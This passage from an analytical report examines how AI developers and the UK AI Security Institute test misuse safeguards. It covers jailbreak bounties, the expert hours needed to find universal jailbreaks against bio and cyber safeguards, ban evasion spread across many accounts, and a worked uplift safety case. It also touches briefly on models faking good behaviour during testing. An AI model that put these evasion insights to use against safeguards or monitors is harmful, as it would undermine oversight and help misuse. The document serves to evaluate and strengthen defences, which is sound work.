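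FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

The British AI Security Institute found more serious problems. It went through four rounds of testing and patching, starting with an older model and older safeguards, and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. The institute had access that no ordinary criminal would have, including to OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and said it would give the institute the updated system for further testing, so at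 least some retesting remained when the agent launched. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but OpenAI does not report the center's findings.

To see whether the agent would help novices, OpenAI gave contractors with scientific training outside biology two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or abrin, a toxin. Each person took one quiz with ordinary internet search and the other with the safeguarded agent. The average abrin score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, while the average anthrax score was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. These results are good evidence against a large benefit, but they do not rule out a moderate one, since the published margins of error imply that the effect on abrin scores could range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

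A bigger problem is that these quizzes last only an hour. OpenAI cites them as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information across many sessions, but it expects a real attacker to need weeks or months.

OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through the process it uses for suspicious accounts. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. This result is encouraging, but people openly trying to extract weapons information are easier to notice than a careful criminal. OpenAI also does not say how long the bans took.

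### After launch

Anthropic promised to reassess its argument at least once a year and to keep watching for public jailbreaks, leaked passwords for exempt accounts, and black-market prices higher than its bounty. If something changes enough to weaken the argument, a named officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic lists other possible measures, such as stronger classifiers and larger rewards, as examples "rather than commitments". OpenAI promised to patch every universal jailbreak it discovers in the agent, hold regular reviews, and revisit its threat model as conditions change, but it set no deadlines.

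Both companies also rely on bounties to find new jailbreaks. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on how good and universal the jailbreak is. It calculates that a skilled person who needs 50 hours to earn the top reward makes $520 an hour. Most participants find nothing, though, so the expected pay is far lower.

OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties. It announced the first in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) on the day the agent launched. Testing was due to begin 12 days later, so the results could not have informed the release decision. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had nearly the same terms, while those of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) differed somewhat. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

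| Announced | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A universal jailbreak that passes a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

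Winning the top prize is harder than carrying out a real attack, because it requires a single prompt for all the questions, while a criminal could adjust the wording for each one. In 2025, OpenAI partly addressed this by offering $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. In both the 2025 and April 2026 programmes, OpenAI pays the full reward only to whoever succeeds first, so a second team has less reason to look for a different jailbreak.

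These announcements give the terms but not the results. Participants in the two 2025 bounties and the ongoing programme must sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public depends on OpenAI to learn what they found. The larger reward does not show whether anyone had won. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had, or because somebody had and it wanted more reports.

The companies also hold back much of the evidence behind the two release decisions. Anthropic published a redacted report and keeps the details of its threat models internal. OpenAI's system card summarises a longer internal report. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside commentary on the card, objects that outsiders would have practically no way to check any claim by OpenAI to have adequate security controls. There are good reasons to keep attack methods and the exact steps of a weapons project secret, but they hardly apply to the number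 of testers, the hours they spent, how many weaknesses they found in each round or how long repairs took. Publishing these figures would help attackers little and let outsiders judge the companies' arguments much better.

### From repairs to sufficiency

Both companies cite repairs in their case for release. Their testers found weaknesses, the company fixed them or had a fix ready, and it judged the system good enough. A fix clearly helps against the attack that prompted it, but the remaining risk comes largely from attacks that nobody has found. The number of repairs is ambiguous evidence of how many of those there are. If OpenAI patched seven universal attacks, there could be one left or dozens.

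OpenAI published only the total number of universal attacks that the AI Security Institute found. The number found in each round would help show whether more remained. Suppose the institute found four in the first round and two, one and none in the next three. Its testers would seem to be running out of attacks to find. If it found one, two, two and two, the total would also be seven, but a fifth round would probably have turned up more.

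Neither company reports whether different teams found the same weaknesses, which would help estimate how many there are in total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked ones appear in the next. If one team finds seven weaknesses, another independently finds six, and five are the same, the estimated total is 7 × 6 ÷ 5, or about eight. If only one is the same, the estimate is 42. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice some are harder to find, so the true total is probably higher.

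Anthropic has evidence that fixing a safeguard after one attack can also protect against others. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a new classifier on them. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and checking it took another one or two hours, although deploying it can take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. Its false-positive rate on one set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

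This result is useful, but the later attackers had designed their attacks to beat the old classifier. If they had faced the new one, they would have tried something else once their methods stopped working. Anthropic's later bounties suggest that some of them would have succeeded, since participants found four universal jailbreaks against a rebuilt version of the original design, though that version may have differed from the one guarding Opus 4.

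Until they are tested, repairs to safeguards mainly show that the earlier version was not ready. A developer can show that the repaired safeguards are sufficient only by having people attack them, ideally people at least as skilled as those who found the original weaknesses. If these attackers fail after a similar effort, their failure limits how common the remaining jailbreaks can be, just as a bounty that nobody claims does.

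### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026. The company no longer described the biological classification as a precaution. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it determined that the model meets its High threshold for biology and its highest threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. The capability tests had also become more ambitious. Those quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) include predicting the results of unpublished experiments and carrying out a simulated laboratory project.

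OpenAI's safeguards did not improve steadily from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests from real users and red-teamers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. While preparing GPT-6.2, it found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, so it adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly, but says the adjustment only partly mitigated the problem.

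SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testing found one such problem. The biosecurity organisation received early access on 26 October and tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the safety checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused 100%. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and found that the model now refused every request, even without the classifiers. It delivered its final report four days before the public release.

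The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout. Testing only the complete system would therefore have missed that the model itself had almost stopped refusing, because the classifiers still blocked the requests. The model would rarely have refused an attacker who got past the classifiers or a trusted customer exempt from them. It could also have given them real help, since a version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task.

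SecureBio's testing is better evidence than either company published in 2025, because SecureBio chose its own methods, tested layers separately, retested the repair before release and published the dates and results itself. Still, OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had complained about and had a week to fix it. A perfect score on the same set of requests shows that OpenAI fixed the responses to those requests, but a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without refusing related ones more often. Evidence about safeguards can also go out of date quickly. The refusal rate was 100% for one model but 2.1% for an early version of a later one.

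### Costly, slow and detectable

Both companies respond that they never promised to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic says that when it set its standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that it aimed to end that. OpenAI argues that the remaining risk is small enough because universal jailbreaks are hard to discover, it may ban or report people who try to get dangerous information, and it can quickly fix any jailbreak that becomes public. On this view, safeguards only have to make misuse difficult, slow and likely to be noticed.

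This is a reasonable standard, and a developer could show it has met it, unlike a standard of perfection. For Opus 4, the best evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes is the 33 to 50 hours people needed in the demonstration. Someone willing to spend months on a weapon could easily spare a little over a working week for a jailbreak. Lack of skill would probably stop more people than lack of time, because only four of the 339 people who got past the first question answered all eight. The evidence that safeguards slow attackers down is weaker. It consists mostly of Anthropic's repair experiment and its unexplained estimate of how often public jailbreaks will be available.

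The evidence on detection is the weakest. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on bounty participants to see how many it would catch, but its launch report gives no results. OpenAI has its two-day test on red-teamers. Neither company reported what share of successful jailbreaks its monitoring detected without a tip-off. That share matters most for private jailbreaks, which nobody is likely to report.

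## The UK AI Security Institute's repeated tests of safeguards

Bounties and company red teams test one developer's safeguards under conditions that developer sets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, has attacked the safeguards of most of the leading companies over more than two years. Its results are probably the closest thing to a consistent record of how hard these safeguards are to break.

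### Five steps from a policy to a decision

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute proposed a five-step procedure for developers to evaluate their safeguards. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

A developer starts by turning its policies into requirements. In the institute's example, a policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute advises the developer to also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The table shows how a hypothetical developer might write such a requirement. All the details and numbers are invented.

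| Step | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| State the requirement | A person with basic programming skills and $5,000 must need at least 100 hours of work to get the model to carry out an attack on a company's network. We assume that this person can open several accounts and reads everything public about jailbreaks. |
| Describe the safeguards | System safeguards, which stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help: refusal training and classifiers. Access safeguards, which keep attackers out: identity checks and bans. Maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working: a bug bounty and weekly classifier updates. |
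| Gather evidence | An outside team attacked the complete system for 400 hours and found its first universal jailbreak after 150. The classifiers blocked 99% of 5,000 saved attacks. |
| Plan for reassessment | We will repeat the outside test every three months and start a review within a day of any public jailbreak. If the first find takes less than 100 hours, we will restrict cybersecurity answers to vetted users. |
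| Judge sufficiency | We explain why 150 expert hours imply at least 100 for the attacker described above, list what the testers did not cover, and attach an outside reviewer's objections. We will publish a redacted version. |

A developer should set its requirement before seeing the test results, because otherwise it can always choose a threshold that it has passed. In this example, 150 expert hours seem to satisfy the requirement comfortably, but only while the jailbreak stays private. If someone posts it online, an attacker may need only minutes. The safeguards would then fail the requirement until the developer fixed the vulnerability, so the argument for release depends as much on the reassessment plan as on the test.

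The institute's own example has no number in it, and no current developer could meet a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" all misuse. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem and covers what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk. The accompanying safety case by Clymer and colleagues measures the effort an attacker needs and uses it in a model of risk. Effort is also the result the institute has reported most often from its own tests, usually as the hours its experts took to find a universal jailbreak.

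### Results from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the institute published early test results for five leading chatbots, which it identified by colour names such as Red and Purple. Four of them were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. In Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4, jailbreaks made the model much worse at science questions. AISI's finding makes that result less reassuring, because it suggests that good jailbreaks need not make a model less accurate.

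The same publication reports the institute's best-known measurement, a comparison of how two leading systems released six months apart handled requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, a roughly forty-fold increase.

| Published | System | Domain | Result | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
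| May 2024 | Five unnamed chatbots | Various | Four highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks | Not given |
| December 2025 | Unnamed earlier system | Biology | Universal jailbreak | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Universal jailbreak | Over 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | Universal jailbreak | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Often "within hours" |

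The forty-fold increase is real progress, but it is easy to overinterpret. The institute does not name the two systems or say whether one company made both. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's red-teaming, Xander Davies says that current models from different companies can take 30 minutes or five hours to jailbreak, so part of the increase could reflect differences between companies. The biological domain is also one of the best defended, and the institute saw much less progress in other domains.

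The 2026 results are for cybersecurity. The institute's attack on GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. GPT-5.6 followed three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls its safeguards the company's most robust yet and reports that those on the main model, Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some let the model find software flaws and develop exploits over long tasks, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

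This shows that experts can still jailbreak a model with a few days' work after a large increase in the amount it blocks. The extra blocking may still have helped, since "within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and the testers may have had better access or better methods than they had for GPT-5.5. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did not publish results for each round, such as the time to the first jailbreak. Those results would help show whether the repairs were making the system harder to break.

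### Why effort is more informative than pass or fail

When every system fails, a pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish one that testers broke in 10 minutes from one that lasted seven hours, so the second system's developer cannot use the result to show that its work made a difference. Recording how long testers take does distinguish them. It also makes unsuccessful tests useful, because a team that gives up after 80 hours has shown that it would have needed more than 80 hours to find its first way past the safeguards.

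Still, Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that the measurement is usually based on finding a single jailbreak. Suppose finding a jailbreak is a matter of luck, with the same chance of success every hour. If one team succeeds after six hours, the average time for teams like it could be from 1.6 to 237 hours, with 95% confidence. With ten independent successes averaging six hours, the range would narrow to between 3.5 and 12.5 hours. Real searches probably depend less on luck than this, because testers build on what they learn, but a developer should not treat "six hours" as a precise property of its system.

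The time testers need also depends heavily on what they are trying to get. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies build some classifiers for a single domain, and domains with few legitimate uses are easier to block. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also did better in biology, catching 94.8% of high-risk examples in the company's own tests, compared with 80.6% in cybersecurity. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, but the effort needed to break biology safeguards shouldn't count as evidence that a model's cybersecurity safeguards are strong enough for release. Coverage can be patchy even within one domain, and the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

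A model's capability is a weak predictor of how well it resists attacks, even though a more capable model might be expected to recognise harmful requests better. In data from a public attack competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in the models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that the weaker system monitoring it does not. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work companies put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will take as long to break as its last one.

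The results also depend on the testers' skill, which changes. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours in 2026 may therefore indicate a stronger defence than seven hours in 2025, so the trend can understate how much developers have improved their safeguards. But the current figure is the relevant one for deciding whether a release is safe, because criminals can improve too.

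Testers with special access can break safeguards much faster. OpenAI helped the institute test ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in several ways, including by providing unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off certain protections and account enforcement so that testers could attack one part at a time. In the GPT-5.6 tests, testers could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Ordinary attackers have no such help, so they would need more time than the institute did, but nobody knows how much more. OpenAI could find out by asking a second team of similar skill to attack the same version through the ordinary product, with account bans in force.

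Automation makes the hours that people spend on testing harder to interpret. OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak, compared with its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% under the same jailbreak, and after repairs it completed none. Before the same launch, the institute's experts were finding universal jailbreaks within hours. An automated search by the developer is therefore no substitute for skilled people, at least with the search methods OpenAI had in July 2026.

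Attackers can also automate their work. An automated attack like the one the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 might need little attention from its user but a lot of computing and many queries, so a count of expert hours would miss most of the resources used. A dollar figure can cover both labor and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its comparison of four models, puts the cost of a reliable jailbreak below $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer would do best to publish hours, computing cost and number of queries together, because different attackers are short of different resources.

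### What expert hours mean for novices

The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its expert to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. This is very likely true, given how few people beat Anthropic's public demonstration. But the institute has not published times for novices, so it is unclear whether a novice would need 70 hours or 7,000, or whether most novices would never succeed.

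Once a method is public, a novice can copy it instead of developing one. This explains some of the forty-fold difference between the two systems. The institute broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability, and that figure leaves out the time the original discoverer spent. For the second, the institute had to invent a new jailbreak, which took seven hours. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer did nothing, others might break the second system in minutes too.

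Expert hours therefore underestimate the effort a novice needs before an attack is published, and may greatly overestimate it afterwards. How much publication reduces that effort depends on the method. Pasting a block of text into a chat takes almost no skill, but an attack that adapts to each refusal or needs special software may still be too hard for most novices until somebody packages it for them. Novices must also be able to use the answers they get. The institute cautions that its measurements record whether a model complied, which "may not be indicative of risk" because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a beginner.

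A developer that wants to make claims about novices after a jailbreak is published needs different evidence. It could give a working jailbreak to people with no experience, time them, and check whether the answers they get are usable. It would also have to show how soon it notices and blocks a published jailbreak. Anthropic's novice trial for Claude Opus 4 came close to the first test, but it measured the quality of the novices' plans, not the effort of using a jailbreak.

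Expert hours still help indicate how long a developer may have before the first good method appears, and how many people could produce one. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay the point at which harmful uses become cheap and widespread, giving others an "adaptation buffer" in which to strengthen their defences. On that view, safeguards only need to hold for a limited time, but a release decision should include an estimate of how long that will be and what defenders will do in the meantime. Neither the GPT-5.5 nor the GPT-5.6 result includes such an estimate. If skilled testers keep finding new jailbreaks within hours, the safeguards alone provide little delay against skilled attackers, and the developer has to rely on detecting and banning them.

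### How far a developer can cite the institute's tests

The institute broke the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reported no confirmation that either launched version was secure. Developers often mention government testing when they release a model, but the published results do not support reading it as a sign of approval.

OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after learning of the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not check whether the final arrangement worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns, but it ran that check itself and describes those campaigns separately from the institute's test. At most, the institute's work supports the claim that skilled outsiders found a serious weakness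 and that OpenAI then tried to fix it.

This dependence on the developer seems to be normal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Davies on what companies do with his team's findings: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". The article also describes a system that gave the team a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The New York Times, whose reporting it carries, agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons. That may well have been sensible while the weakness was open, but the public knows of a dangerous failure and cannot connect it to a product. The public cannot connect the institute's December 2025 figures to products either, so it cannot hold any company to these results.

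Named results have mostly come from the developers' own publications. OpenAI deserves credit for including some that reflect badly on its safeguards, which also makes it less likely that it was publishing only good news. But its disclosures vary between launches. The jailbreak testing section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests by SecureBio and four private red-teaming firms, but gives no result from the institute. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Perhaps the institute did not test Astra's safeguards, or tested them and found nothing, or found something that OpenAI left out. These possibilities have very different implications for the release, and Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

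The private firms' failure to find a severe jailbreak is some evidence for the safeguards, especially as the firms could see which parts had blocked them. But four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch. The institute still expected more jailbreaks to be found. It is therefore weaker evidence when private testers find nothing than when the institute finds nothing.

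As of early 2026, no British law made the institute's tests compulsory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give the institute access before release. A company with weak safeguards can therefore stay out of the record by not taking part, and the companies that do take part, which also included Anthropic with Claude Fable 5, may look worse than those that do not.

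A developer can reasonably cite the institute's tests as evidence of how much effort a capable attacker needs, provided that it publishes enough for readers to interpret the reported effort. It should state which version the institute attacked and how that version differed from the launched one, who chose the harmful requests, what access the testers had, how long each vulnerability took to find, and whether the institute retested the final safeguards. The institute should also be free to publish a short statement of its own, including anything it could not verify. Without these details, "tested by the UK government" shows only that a test took place, and a developer should give it no weight when arguing that its safeguards are sufficient.

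## A worked safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer can't decide whether to release a system just from knowing that an expert needed seven hours to break it. That much effort might deter most of the people who would misuse the model, or hardly any of them. Clymer and colleagues, half of whom work at the AI Security Institute, try to connect effort to risk by writing a safety case for their hypothetical assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

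### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which uses only capability tests to show that an attacker who got past all the safeguards would still gain little. The developer therefore does not have to show that the safeguards work.

Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have ruled out an inability argument for their assistant, so the developer must argue that safeguards reduce the risk to roughly that of a less capable model without safeguards. This argument takes much more work to keep current than an inability argument, because a working safeguard can suddenly fail when someone posts a jailbreak online, while capability tests of a finished model stay informative until people find better ways to use it.

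Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction and call a case of this second type "red teamed". In its summary of the paper, AISI also mentions the approach of preparing society for the new capability, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

### The claims and their evidence

The safety case is a tree of claims. Its top claim is about expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or dollars per year.

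| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C0. With its safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm of a certain class by more than a set threshold. | The claims below |
| C1. The assistant could raise it that much only by helping novices along one particular route. | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
| C2. Along that route, the risk stays below the threshold while the safeguards and policies are in place. | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
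| C2.1. The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. | Written policies |
| C2.2. The safeguard tests give a cautious estimate of the risk up to one month ahead. | Red-team results, a separate test of account bans, a risk calculation and a simulation |
| C2.3. That estimate is below the threshold. | The result of the calculation |
| C3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working. | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

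C1 greatly narrows the problem. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The developer's main argument is about safeguards, but it still needs an inability argument for experts, organised groups and every other route to the same harm, and C1 is that argument. OpenAI could not have claimed C1 for ChatGPT agent, because its plans also covered experts who want to modify a known pathogen. It would have needed a second branch for those experts, with its own tests.

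Most of the technical evidence supports C2.2. The red team's requests must represent what an attacker would ask at each stage, and the people who build the safeguards must not see them in advance. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than the live ones. The red-teamers must be more competent on average than novices, at least as well resourced, and motivated to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and checking that none owns shares in the company. The model must also behave in the tests as it would in use. The paper's main evidence for this is its judgement that language models in May 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer has to reassess this for each new model.

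C3 is easy to overlook, but a developer can break it without any attack. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, it changed the safeguards that its earlier tests had covered. A developer relying on this safety case would have to rerun the tests before making such a change.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

Each red-teamer tries to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer then plots an evasion-cost curve for each red-teamer, which shows how many requests they got fulfilled against the time they spent getting past the safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends the result to cover more requests and more time.

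The curve's shape shows what kind of jailbreaks the red team found. It climbs slowly if every request needs its own jailbreak, because each answer takes more hours. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat during the search and then rises sharply. The AI Security Institute's seven hours is roughly when one such curve turned upwards.

A similar curve exists for hacking, measured in queries instead of hours. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set two automated attackers the same 100 harmful goals against Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The newer attacker achieved half of the goals with 30 queries per goal, while the older one needed 131. With 256 queries per goal, the newer attacker achieved 84% of the goals and the older one 54%. Both faced the same defences, so a developer that had tested with only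 the older attacker would have overestimated the number of queries needed to achieve half the goals by more than a factor of four.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately because repeatedly banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more. In the main test, the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and regain access, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't try. For example, if a red-teamer spends 30 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned three times, with a penalty of 10 hours per ban, the estimated time to evade the safeguards is 60 hours.

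This method could overestimate how much bans hinder an attacker who uses several accounts at once and does too little on each to get banned. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a standard monitor caught cyber misuse spread over many accounts only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. A monitor that compared accounts caught such misuse about 30% earlier in simulated traffic, though its advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew. A red team that uses one account at a time would not reveal this weakness.

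A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests in one afternoon, before the next daily update to the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could make use of only about three answers a day before having to act on them. The developer therefore updates the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. For the test to be fair, these updates should use only what the live system would have detected, not the successes red-teamers submit for grading, because a criminal wouldn't report those to the developer.

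### From evasion cost to added risk

The next step is to calculate how much harm the assistant adds in spite of its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this the uplift. Their formulas are:

*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

*R* = *aD* ∫ p(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | Uplift: the expected yearly harm that the guarded assistant adds | Calculation |
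| *R*(none), *R*(post) | Expected yearly harm without the assistant, and with the guarded assistant | Calculation |
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts |
| *f*(*t*) | Probability density of the time *t* that an attacker is willing to invest | Experts |
| p_none(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts |
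| p_pre(*t*) | The same chance with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| p_post(*t*) | The same chance with the assistant and its safeguards | Calculation |
| *r* | Number of harmful requests fulfilled | Variable |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Safeguard tests |

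The second formula averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. *R*(none) uses p_none for p, and *R*(post) uses p_post. The paper's printed equation for *R*(none) contains p_pre, which must be a slip, since the paper's definitions require p_none. With p_pre, the formula would compare the guarded assistant with an unguarded one, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the uplift negative.

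The third formula uses the red-team results. Without safeguards, an attacker who needs *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* to get them. With safeguards, the same attacker takes *E*(*r*) longer to reach the same chance of success. Making an inability argument means claiming that p_pre is hardly higher than p_none, so the uplift would be small even if evasion took no extra time.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formulas behave. Attackers spend 4, 12 or 26 weeks, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the average is 9.4 weeks. After *t* weeks, the chance of success is 0.002*t* without the assistant and 0.01*t* with an unguarded one. The safeguards could fail in two ways: evasion could double the time that every request takes, or a universal jailbreak could take the attacker one week, once, and add no time to later requests.

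| | Chance of success after *t* weeks | Average chance of success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.002*t* | 1.88% | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 0.01*t* | 9.4% | 0.0752*aD* |
| Evasion doubles the time for every request | 0.005*t* | 4.7% | 0.0282*aD* |
| Universal jailbreak costs one week | 0.01(*t* − 1) | 8.4% | 0.0652*aD* |

Doubling the time each request takes removes 62.5% of the uplift, while losing a week to the jailbreak removes only 13%. Much of the difference comes from the most patient attackers. Someone with 26 weeks has a 26% chance of success with an unguarded assistant and a 25% chance after losing a week to the jailbreak. If every request takes twice as long, the chance falls to 13%.

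The four people who succeeded in Anthropic's public demonstration took about one week. The AI Security Institute's seven hours, treated as a one-off delay in a 40-hour week, would remove only about 2% of the uplift. A one-off delay would have to last about six weeks to reduce the uplift as much as doubling the time would, assuming that attackers stop using the assistant when they would do better without it.

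That assumption is missing from the third formula. If evasion made every request take ten times as long, p_post would be 0.001*t*, which is less than the chance of success without the assistant. The formula would then imply that the safeguards make the world safer than if the assistant did not exist. In practice, the attacker would return to ordinary internet searches, so the developer should never let p_post fall below p_none. In the illustration, the uplift reaches zero when evasion makes every request take five times as long. Safeguards can therefore remove all the uplift without being unbreakable, as long as getting past them adds at least as much time as the assistant saves.

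To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer needs an estimate of absolute harm as well as percentages. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. If the percentages in the illustration applied to that figure, doubling the attacker's time would leave 4,500 of those deaths, and the one-week jailbreak would leave about 10,400. A developer with a threshold of 1,000 expected deaths a year would have to reject both.

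### Testing and responding after release

The safety case includes three policies. The developer tests the safeguards first and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, with red-teamers who may search for months, follow social media and buy jailbreaks. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

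To find out whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which attackers start at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace. In the published run, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response leaves the developer up to two months to notice the jailbreak.

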